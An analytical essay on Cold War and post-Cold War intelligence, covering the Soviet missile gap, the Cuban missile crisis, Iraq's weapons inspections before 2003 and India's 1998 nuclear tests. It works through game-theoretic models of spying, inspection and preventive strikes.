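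The shootdown of Powers's U-2 also prolonged the belief in a missile gap. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where the Soviets were building ICBM sites. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose internal history Bird and Bird include, believed that his photographs would have identified both sites. Without them, the intelligence agencies had little new evidence. In August 1960, they admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (State Department text) that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. Their forecasts for mid-1963 still ranged from 200 to 700 launchers.

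### Corona and the end of the gap

Later that month the CIA recovered the first film from Corona, a satellite that photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule. This mission produced more usable photography of the country than all the U-2 flights together. The images were much less sharp, but no pilot was at risk, and Corona could eventually cover enough ground to show where missiles were absent. The next successful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk.

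In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed, although the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time. By that summer analysts had used better satellite images to identify two ICBM complexes and rule out many other suspected sites.

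The table shows how American estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 changed. It draws on Parkinson and Potter, the CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The main figure in the September 1961 estimate is for that month, not mid-1961.

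| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the majority range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| Actual number, as later established | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In September 1961 a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence and concluded that the Soviet missiles could not support an adequate first strike. This was welcome news in Washington, since Khrushchev was again threatening the Western position in Berlin. But the United States had already responded to the bluff he was using to hide Soviet inferiority. After Sputnik it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, which helped put it well ahead by 1961, if not earlier.

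The September estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. These missiles were real, but they could not reach the United States from Soviet soil.

### The speech of October 1961

Word of the new estimate leaked within days. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had far fewer than 50 ICBMs. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made the point officially in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* called the speech the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia and said President Kennedy had approved it. Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. According to the Realtime1960s blog post *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*,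 he warned that an attack that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction".

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric linked the speech to the dispute over access to Berlin and to discussions with the NATO allies. In another passage, published by WGBH, he added that the administration did not want to look weak to Khrushchev after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961.

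### Did the exposure put missiles in Cuba?

In May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev proposed to his colleagues that they secretly station nuclear missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that the Americans drove him to it by revealing how few missiles he had. As long as others believed he had a large missile force, he could bargain over Berlin as if he did. Once they stopped believing it, he needed real missiles, and the second generation of Soviet ICBMs was only beginning to arrive.

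In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers. The plan for Cuba called for 24 launchers for medium-range missiles and 16 for a longer-range type, which would roughly double the number of Soviet land-based launchers that could hit the United States. The Soviet Union already had many medium-range missiles, so moving some of them to Cuba was faster and cheaper than building ICBMs. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened out what the West called the balance of power.

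In the same passage, however, he said his main purpose was to protect Cuba, and much of the evidence supports him. The United States had already sponsored one invasion of the island. In November 1961 Kennedy approved Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign to overthrow Fidel Castro's government, and in the spring of 1962 American forces held large landing exercises in the Caribbean. Notes from the Soviet leadership's May 1962 meeting describe the missiles as a way to help Cuba survive. Khrushchev also withdrew the missiles in return for a promise that the United States would not invade, although Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as well.

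In *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow argue that defending Cuba did not require missiles that could reach Washington, because Soviet troops or short-range nuclear weapons would have protected the island with much less risk. Castro wanted to announce the agreement, which would have deterred an invasion at once, but Khrushchev insisted on secrecy until the missiles were ready. Castro later said that Cuba had accepted the missiles mainly to strengthen the socialist camp.

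The two motives are compatible, since the threat to Cuba explains why Khrushchev chose that island and Soviet weakness in ICBMs explains why he chose those missiles. It is harder to establish how much the exposure of that weakness added, because American missiles were multiplying and Khrushchev would have wanted to catch up even if Washington had said nothing. The bluff had also been weakened before Gilpatric's speech. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told reporters early in 1961 that he had found no missile gap, and Alsop's column had also appeared before the speech. It is therefore more defensible to say that the exposure, over several months, took away Khrushchev's easiest substitute for a real missile force. The claim that the speech caused the Cuban deployment is too strong.

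Washington could benefit from what it had learned without a public speech. Khrushchev already knew that he was weak, and once Kennedy knew it too, he could hold firm over Berlin. Going public changed what other governments believed, which reassured America's allies and damaged Khrushchev's standing. Khrushchev could then make concessions, build more missiles or look for a faster way to strengthen his position. He had already made one concession on 17 October, a few days before the speech, when he dropped his end-of-year deadline for a Berlin settlement. New ICBMs would take time, and putting missiles in Cuba would be quicker. Similarly, in the worked game, a B that expects A to see its weakness chooses to arm. A government that exposes a bluff needs to consider how its rival might respond, and the Kennedy administration did not expect Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

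### Finding the missiles

In August 1962 CIA analysts noticed a sharp increase in Soviet arms shipments to Cuba. A U-2 flight over the island on 5 August was too early to detect the construction, but the next, on 29 August, found at least eight sites for the type of anti-aircraft missile that had brought Powers down. John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles at the CIA, reasoned that the Soviets would install them only to protect something important, such as nuclear missiles, but few agreed. On 19 September US intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate that a nuclear deployment was unlikely, because the Soviet Union had never put such missiles even in its Eastern European satellite states.

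The anti-aircraft missiles also made the Americans, who had lost a U-2 in 1960, more cautious, and this caution made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide its nuclear missiles. On 10 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected to two long flights over the parts of Cuba that the last two missions had missed. Officials replaced them with four shorter missions, two over the island and two along its coast, that kept away from the known anti-aircraft sites. Bad weather caused further delay, and the first Soviet nuclear missiles arrived during this period. Satellites were no help because they passed over Cuba after the day's clouds had formed. No American plane photographed the western end of the island, where the missiles were going, between 29 August and 14 October.

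Reports from people in Cuba who thought they had seen medium-range missiles finally led to a plan to photograph the west of the island. A CIA colonel put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, and Kennedy approved the flight, which took place on 14 October. The next evening analysts found medium-range missile sites near San Cristóbal in the photographs, and Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October.

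Kennedy had almost a week before he had to say anything publicly. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites, but over several days they worked out a naval blockade instead, which Kennedy announced on 22 October. He had this time because the photographs had caught the sites before they were finished, and the manuals that Penkovsky had copied helped analysts judge how soon the missiles could fire. Khrushchev had planned to announce the deployment in November, after the American congressional elections. Kennedy would then have faced a finished force and could not have stopped part of it at sea. The photographs also gave the United States evidence that other governments could check, and the American ambassador showed them at the United Nations on 25 October.

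The Air Force got its targets from the same photographs. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at most about 90 percent of the known missiles. The risk that some would survive was one reason Kennedy chose the blockade. If he had concluded from the photographs that one raid would destroy every missile, the case for attacking would have been much stronger.

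On 27 October an anti-aircraft missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately, and Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles.

### What the photographs did not show

American analysts thought there might be nuclear warheads in Cuba but never confirmed it. According to Soviet and Russian accounts published decades later, there were about 160. Around 100 of these were for short-range weapons, mainly cruise missiles for defending the coast and a few battlefield rockets called Lunas. American planes photographed a Luna launcher during the crisis, but it could also fire conventional warheads, and analysts had no evidence that nuclear ones had come with it. At the time of Kennedy's announcement, the CIA also thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were about 42,000.

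The Pentagon was preparing an invasion with more than 100,000 troops in case the blockade failed. Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission, but he had the warheads, and a landing might have cut him off from Moscow. McNamara learned only in 1992 that the short-range warheads had been in Cuba. A Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment told him at a conference in Havana.

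## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: attack on an imperfect report

In 1962, American analysts failed to confirm that the Soviet Union had delivered nuclear warheads to Cuba. Forty years later, American analysts reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and an active nuclear programme, but the weapons did not exist and the programme had ended. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and gave these weapons as their main reason.

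### What Iraq hid

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and every missile with a range of more than 150 km. The Council would keep sanctions in place, including a ban on oil sales, until Iraq complied. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), searched for the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated the nuclear programme.

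Iraq declared some missiles and chemical weapons but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes. In June 1991 inspectors found Iraqi lorries removing uranium enrichment equipment, and soldiers fired warning shots to keep the inspectors away. The inspectors soon uncovered a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had detected before the Gulf War. After that, the agencies did not want to underestimate Iraq again.

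Iraq then got rid of most of what it was hiding, also in secret. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a Harvard seminar, the regime destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion. According to the key findings of its 2004 report, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq held back some missiles until late 1991 so that it could rebuild the force later, then sacrificed them in the hope of a quick end to sanctions. No inspector watched the destruction, so Iraq could not prove afterwards that it had happened.

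In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. It admitted that it had hidden missiles and that its biological weapons programme had gone much further than it had said. Kamel told UN interviewers that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. This was essentially true, but the inspectors had just learned how much Iraq had lied and responded with more intrusive searches.

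### Why Saddam did not open up

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam's main aim from 1991 was to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980–1988 war, and that his arsenal had deterred the American-led coalition from going further after it liberated Kuwait in 1991. Iran was the main reason he wanted the weapons back. He had no written plan, and his subordinates inferred his wishes from occasional remarks. The Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution, so its account of his intentions is less certain than its findings about the weapons.

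A common explanation for Saddam Hussein's behaviour is that he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to think he might still have banned weapons. If he had disclosed everything to the inspectors, these rivals would have learned that he did not.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how each new Iraqi disclosure made the sanctions less likely to end, while continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but according to the Belfer Center they kept acting as if they had something to hide.

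Over time, the sanctions also hurt Saddam less. From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other civilian goods. The regime raised more than $11 billion before the war through kickbacks on these contracts, oil smuggling and illicit trade deals with other governments. The Survey Group judged that by the end of 1999 the sanctions were close to collapse in practice. Saddam could reasonably expect to outlast them without confessing anything more.

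### Spies among the inspectors

Saddam also had reason to fear that inspections would help his enemies kill or overthrow him. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it relied on governments for tips, experts and equipment, and an American U-2 photographed Iraq on its behalf. By 1996 it was investigating how Iraq hid things, and it suspected the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which had helped with the concealment in 1991. These organisations also protected Saddam, so anyone who learned how they moved and communicated would learn a great deal about how to find him.

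The inspectors listened to these units' radio traffic with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. In June 1996, inspectors were demanding entry to the units' sites while the Iraqi security services were breaking up a coup plot backed by the CIA. Iraqi intelligence could hear some of the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls, and it knew by early 1998 that the inspectors were working with Israel.

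In December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Many of the targets belonged to the security organisations that the inspectors had been investigating. The following month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to plant its own listening devices in Iraq. The reports supported Iraq's long-standing charge that the inspectors were spies, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

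The United States lost its best source on Saddam's weapons by using the inspectors to watch his security forces. Inspectors could go inside buildings and take samples, which satellites could not do.

### The reports before the invasion

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Energy Department experts doubted the main evidence for it, aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, because the tubes suited ordinary artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mostly from one defector in Germany, who later admitted making it up.

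Under threat of invasion, Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stocks of forbidden weapons, but they found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samud II, that could fly slightly farther than the rules allowed. Iraq began to destroy these missiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, was less definite about the other weapons because Iraq could not account for all its old stocks. He asked for more months of inspections, but the invasion began on 20 March.

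The Survey Group then searched Iraq without restrictions. By October 2003 it had found remnants of programmes, including secret laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological weapons research, but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation. The group's final report a year later concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". The group also found plans for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 km, but none had reached production. The British Iraq Inquiry notes that the group left open a small possibility that weapons remained. American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these dated from the 1980s.

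The agencies were therefore wrong about what Iraq had and largely right that Saddam wanted to rebuild it one day.

### Hidden investment and mistaken war

In their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro treat the invasion as a consequence of hidden investment. Most earlier models of the commitment problem took shifts in power as given. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state causes the shift by investing in a weapon that takes time to build, and its rival can attack before the weapon is ready.

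If the rival can see the investment, peace holds however large the power shift would be. The earlier example of a stake divided every year, worth 10 in all, shows why, although the figures here are illustrative and do not come from their article. In that example A's chance of winning rose from 0.4 to 0.8 by itself. Suppose instead that A must buy arms to get the increase, and that they cost 0.9 and take a year to build. If B sees A arming, it will attack, because fighting is still better for it than waiting. A would then get 3 from the war, less the cost of the arms. A can get 4 by not arming and continuing to take 0.4 a year, so it doesn't arm.

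If B cannot see what A is doing, no predictable choice is stable, for the same reason as in the bargaining game. If B trusted A not to arm, A would gain by arming, because it would take 0.4 this year and 0.9 a year afterwards, which is worth 8.5, or 7.6 after the cost of the arms. If B were sure that A was arming, it would attack, and A would do better not to arm. In equilibrium, A arms with probability 2/9 and B attacks with probability 0.8, so seven in every nine attacks hit a state that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro call such an attack a mistaken war, although neither side has made an error of reasoning.

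They find that war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the power shift grows relative to the losses from a preventive attack. In their view, Washington expected few losses in a war with Iraq, as in 1991, and thought that nuclear weapons would protect Saddam from any attempt to overthrow him. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less confident that their agencies would detect a threat in time and more worried that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but attacking it would have led to far greater losses because it could do great damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons.

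Some scholars prefer a psychological explanation. They argue that the Bush administration was already convinced that Iraq had the weapons, ignored evidence that it did not, and barely considered what occupying the country would cost. Debs and Monteiro concede that their theory cannot explain why the administration saw a nuclear Iraq as such a grave danger.

### Did better information come too late?

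William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, objected on the same blog that imperfect information cannot explain the war. He agreed that it could explain Saddam's behaviour until early 2003. The United States had answered earlier violations with occasional air strikes, which Saddam may have been willing to accept to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons. By the middle of February there were 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, and Saddam could no longer doubt the threat, so Iraq began to cooperate. Blix later wrote that his Iraqi counterparts had become "almost frantic" in supplying material, and that they had not denied the inspectors access. Spaniel argued that if Washington's problem had been a lack of information, it would have started to negotiate at this point.

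Spaniel also thought that inspections could make arming more expensive, as well as improve information. In the example above, A would want at least 0.8 of the stake every year in return for not arming. This would leave B with a total of 2, less than the 5 it expects from war, so B would rather fight. Suppose that inspectors now watch the places where weapons are cheapest to build, which raises the cost of arming from 0.9 to 4. A would then settle for about 0.46 a year. B would keep about 5.4, so it would prefer this deal to war, and it would not need to see what A was doing. A would also gain, getting about 4.6 instead of the 3.2 it averages when B cannot see its choice. If the cost rose above 4.5, A would not arm even without a concession.

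Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's quotation came from his memoirs, and that his reports to the UN were ambiguous up to the war. They added that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it could not have been sure of detecting a later one.

The first reply works better for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because ElBaradei's nuclear report was clear. The second shifts the explanation from what Iraq was doing in 2003 to what Saddam might do later, which no report about the present could settle. Inspectors who stayed in Iraq could have reduced that risk. But Saddam had let them in because an army was assembling on his border, and the United States would have needed a cheaper way to keep up the pressure after the army went home.

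### A spy, an inspection and a bomb

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, include both a spy and an offer of inspection in one model. One state, the target, wants a nuclear bomb, and another, the attacker, wants to stop it.

The target secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it does not build one, it can open its facilities to a full inspection, which proves it has no bomb and ends the game in peace. If there is no inspection, the attacker's spy reports either "bomb" or "no bomb", with a precision both sides know. The attacker then decides whether to strike. A strike always destroys any bomb the target has but leaves its government in power. Having a bomb includes being within a year or two of one, so the model can also apply to disputes about how far a programme has got, as with Iran after 2002.

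The table gives the payoffs in the example that Jelnov and colleagues work through, with their symbols.

| | No strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds | Target 1, attacker 0 | Target 0, attacker 0.7 (w<sub>2</sub>) |
| Target stays closed without building | Target 0.15 (w<sub>1</sub>), attacker 1 | Target 0.1 (r<sub>1</sub>), attacker 0.2 (r<sub>2</sub>) |
| Target opens up | Target 0.15 less the cost of inspection, attacker 1 | Does not arise |

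The attacker's worst outcome is a bomb that survives, and it would rather strike a state with no bomb than let that happen. The target badly wants the bomb, and if it has none, a strike lowers its payoff by only 0.05.

Targets differ in how much they mind inspection. A high-cost target would rather be struck than inspected, because inspection would lose it too much standing at home or among its neighbours. A low-cost target would accept inspection to avoid a strike, although it would prefer to avoid both. In the example, inspection costs the low-cost target 0.015 and the high-cost one more than 0.05. Nine in ten targets are high-cost, and the attacker cannot tell which kind it faces.

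A mistaken strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, and missing a bomb lowers it by 0.7, so the attacker strikes if it thinks the chance of a bomb is above 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. Without a spy, the low-cost target opens up. The high-cost target builds with that same probability of 0.53, and the attacker strikes a closed target with probability 0.89. The attacker strikes this often because the target gains so much from a bomb that only a high risk of losing it makes not building equally attractive.

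### The aggressive and the cautious attacker

With a spy, the result depends on whether precision is above or below a threshold, which is (1 − r<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>). For these payoffs it is 0.857. (The article prints 0.818, which does not follow from its own formula.)

When the report's precision is below the threshold, the attacker is aggressive, always striking after a "bomb" report and sometimes after a "no bomb" report. Above the threshold it is cautious. It never strikes after a "no bomb" report and sometimes holds back even after a "bomb" report. The attacker can be aggressive only if r<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>1</sub> add up to less than 1, so a target that is fairly content without a bomb faces a cautious attacker at any level of precision.

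The next table is calculated from the formulas of Jelnov and colleagues. The last column shows the highest inspection cost at which a target would still open up to inspection. The low-cost target, whose cost is 0.015, opens up if the figure in that column is higher.

| Precision of the spy | Chance that the target builds | Chance of a strike | Chance of a strike on a target with no bomb | Highest acceptable inspection cost |
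|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spy | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

At a precision of 0.8, Jelnov and colleagues report 0.333 as the highest acceptable cost, but their formula gives 0.025. The low-cost target opens up with either number, so their conclusion still holds.

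Their most striking result, which comes from this row, is that a state without a bomb has a one in two chance of being attacked. Of 100 high-cost targets, about 82 build a bomb and 18 do not. The spy misses 16 of the 82 bombs and correctly reports "no bomb" for 14 of the 18 states without one. So 16 of about 31 "no bomb" reports are wrong, and the attacker is barely willing to strike after one. A state that has built nothing is therefore attacked 37.5 percent of the time even when the spy reports this correctly. If the spy wrongly reports a bomb, an attack is certain.

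A spy with a precision of 0.9 leads to far fewer strikes than one with a precision of 0.8, but the attacker is less sure about each strike. Of 100 targets, about 11 build a bomb. The spy detects 10 of them and raises false alarms about 9 of the other 89. Nearly half of the "bomb" reports are wrong, so nearly half of the strikes hit a state with no bomb. At a precision of 0.8, only one in nine strikes does, because far more targets have built a bomb.

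### Why a better spy means fewer bombs and fewer strikes

Once a spy's precision is above the threshold, making the spy more precise deters both sides. The target expects the spy to detect a bomb and the attacker to destroy it, so the target rarely builds one. The attacker knows that because bombs are rare, a "bomb" report may well be a false alarm, so it does not always strike. With a perfect spy, the target never builds a bomb and the attacker never strikes.

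Below the threshold, a better spy still makes strikes less likely overall in the table, but building becomes more common. The attacker already strikes after every "bomb" report, so a builder can escape a strike only if the spy misses the bomb. As reports improve, the attacker trusts "no bomb" reports more and strikes less often after them, so a missed bomb is safer. The chance of building reaches 0.87 just below the threshold and drops to 0.16 just above it. In their introduction, Jelnov and colleagues write that worse intelligence never makes building less likely, but by their own formulas it does below the threshold.

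The bargaining game gave the opposite result, with B always arming when the spy was perfect. The results differ because in that game A responds to a report of arms with a better offer, so B wants A to see its weapons. Here the attacker responds by destroying the weapon, so the target gains from building only if the attacker doesn't find out.

The high-cost target's average payoff rises from 0.105 without a spy to 0.125 with a spy of precision 0.8 and 0.148 at 0.95, because the attacker strikes less often. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a target could benefit from improving its enemy's intelligence, for example by leaking information.

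Better spying also makes the low-cost target less willing to accept inspection. Inspection protects it against a strike, and that protection is worth less when the spy makes a strike unlikely. Accepting inspection gives the low-cost target 0.135 at any precision. Refusing gives it 0.125 at a precision of 0.8 and 0.145 at 0.9, so it switches from accepting to refusing in between, at about 0.84, when the attacker is still aggressive. At that switch, a slightly better spy raises the overall chance of a strike from about 0.71 to 0.78. Once both types refuse inspection, the attacker can no longer infer from a refusal which type it faces.

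### How well the model fits Iraq

Jelnov and colleagues see Saddam as a target who would not open up, and they suggest that the United States might have attacked even if its intelligence had indicated no weapons. Something close to this happened on the nuclear question. The IAEA correctly reported no programme, and the invasion went ahead anyway. The reason was partly the same as in the model. American officials gave little weight to a clean report because they remembered 1991, when Iraq had hidden a large programme.

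The model assumes that both sides know how good the spy is, but in 2002 the American agencies thought their reports were much better than they were. Using the figures above, suppose both sides believe the spy's precision is 0.95 and act on that, but it is really 0.6. The target builds only 6 percent of the time, but the spy raises a false alarm in about 40 percent of the other cases instead of 5 percent. The chance of a strike on a state with no bomb is then 0.34, compared with 0.04 if the precision really were 0.95. If both sides knew the spy was poor, the chance would be 0.28, so in this model overconfidence in a poor spy makes a mistaken strike more likely.

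The model also assumes that the target cannot affect the spy's precision. Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could let the target conceal its work. Iraq spent years trying to mislead inspectors and spies, and India concealed its preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. Unusually, Iraq's secrecy in 1991 hid the fact that the weapons were gone. In the model, a target gains when its enemy has accurate intelligence, so Saddam should have helped the Americans see the truth. He had reasons not to, such as his fear of Iran and of assassination, but the model can treat these only as a high cost of inspection. The American use of UNSCOM for spying raised that cost further.

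In the model, an inspection immediately shows whether a state has secretly armed, and the attacker never strikes a state that has opened up to inspectors. In Iraq, inspectors could find a site empty, but they could not prove that nothing was hidden elsewhere. Spaniel pointed out that Saddam had mostly opened up by March 2003, but the United States attacked anyway.

The strike in the model is also limited, and the target's government survives it. Saddam seems to have expected something similar, since he did not believe coalition ground forces would reach the heart of Iraq. If he had known the war would remove him, he might have preferred inspection much earlier.

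The attacker's payoffs may be the part of the model that fits Iraq worst. If the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam whatever weapons he had, a strike on an unarmed Iraq would have been worth almost as much to it as peace. If the payoff from such a strike were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the attacker would strike whenever it thought the chance of a bomb was above 0.125, so intelligence would seldom change its decision. Fear of terrorism has a similar effect. Debs and Monteiro cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated a small chance of a catastrophe as a certainty. In the model, an attacker would strike on a one percent chance of a bomb only if a missed bomb were 99 times as bad as a mistaken strike. A target that understood this would hardly ever build. Without a spy, the attacker would still strike as often as before, and 99 of every 100 strikes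 on closed targets would be mistaken.

Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 model, in which doubt about weapons can keep the peace. In the 2008 model, the strong state may attack if the weak state has no weapon, but a bomb deters the strong state unless it thinks the weak one is crazy enough to pass weapons to terrorists. Uncertainty therefore protects the weak state and reduces its need to build a bomb. Saddam's ambiguity about his weapons makes sense against Iran, which a chemical arsenal might have deterred, but it was dangerous against the United States, which was more likely to attack if it thought he had them.

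*Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), a sequel by the same team, considers a target that may want to be attacked by mistake because the attack would win it sympathy at home and abroad. Against such a target, even nearly perfect intelligence that correctly reports no bomb may not prevent a strike. Jelnov and colleagues think Saddam's conduct is consistent with this motive, but his officials tried to satisfy the inspectors in the last weeks before the war, which suggests otherwise.

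## India's nuclear tests, 1995 to 1998: what a state learns when it is shown the evidence

In 1995, American satellites detected India preparing a nuclear test at a desert site, and an American ambassador showed Indian officials photographic evidence. In 1998, the United States failed to notice that India was about to test nuclear weapons at the same site.

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. It refused to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, because it thought the treaty discriminated against those states. It developed its nuclear capability without declaring an arsenal, and put off further tests partly because of international pressure.

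### The photograph of December 1995

In 1995 Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorised preparations for a test at Pokhran, in the north-western desert. A collection of declassified American records edited by Burr (2013) shows how hard it was to interpret the satellite pictures. One e-mail described the evidence as "clear as mud". Analysts tracked cables that might lead to a test device, but when the cables seemed to change shape, the analysts could not tell whether someone had moved them or the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

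On 10 December the State Department told its embassy to express "grave concerns". Within days the ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire" on India. According to Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, Wisner showed the photograph because the Indians had asked why Washington expected a test. President Clinton called Rao, who said that India would act "responsibly".

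Washington also asked Japan and other governments to press India, but it wanted no publicity. On 15 December the *New York Times* published the story anyway. The State Department was worried that Pakistan would respond with nuclear steps of its own, and it then sought China's help in urging Pakistan to hold back.

India did not test, but it is unclear how much the photograph contributed to this. The National Security Archive credits American pressure. Burr thinks Rao was not going to test, partly because he had mixed feelings about nuclear weapons. American officials already doubted that he had decided to test. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising a test. The analyst also thought Rao wanted to avoid sanctions and continue his economic reforms, so outside pressure may have restrained him even before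 Wisner's visit.

### The tests of May 1998

Rao's government fell in 1996. His successor, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), authorised new preparations but lost power in less than two weeks. That August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" He returned to office in March 1998 on a platform that included nuclear weapons.

In the months before the tests, American officials raised nuclear restraint with India in about 20 high-level contacts. Indian leaders replied that they were unlikely to do anything hasty and were reviewing their security policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998), by Richard Best. India carried out three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two days later announced two more. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 May.

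Clark describes how India hid the preparations. Crews worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn, and covered the shafts and cables. Scientists travelled under false names and wore military clothing at the site, and only a few officials knew about the plan. India also made its preparations for a minor missile test on the opposite side of the country look like those for a more important test, to draw the satellites away.

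Clark takes the last detail from an Indian newspaper report published days after the tests, and its effect is disputed. He cites reports that the satellites took few or no pictures of Pokhran, but Burr writes that satellite images could have given early warning and that analysts did not examine them in time. If Burr is right, the failure was in Washington's analysis rather than in the satellite coverage.

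The CIA's director, George Tenet, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure. Jeremiah's report was secret, but officials released its general findings. He called for faster tools for searching the data, better coordination of the systems that collect it, and a manager with authority to enforce the director's priorities. These proposals addressed American weaknesses that would have mattered even if India had hidden nothing. Tenet accepted the criticism in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998): "We did not get it right. Period." According to Best, many observers and senior intelligence officials thought the election of a government committed to nuclear weapons should have prompted a closer watch.

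### How much did India learn in 1995?

Clark gives the strongest version of the claim that the United States taught India how to hide its test preparations. He argues that Wisner's visit gave India an excellent understanding of the signs analysts looked for, and that India then avoided each of them. India's later precautions fit this account, since it took care to hide the movement of vehicles and test equipment that the 1995 pictures had shown. Burr agrees that India learned from 1995, but says it also learned from "other earlier episodes".

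Accounts differ on how much evidence India saw. Burr mentions one photograph, while the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Washington had supplied several. India would also have learned from the newspaper leak that the Americans were watching Pokhran, even if Wisner had not shown his photograph. Geospatial World, an Indian trade magazine, contrasts India's secrecy in 1998 with the events of 1995, when American newspapers reported the satellite findings.

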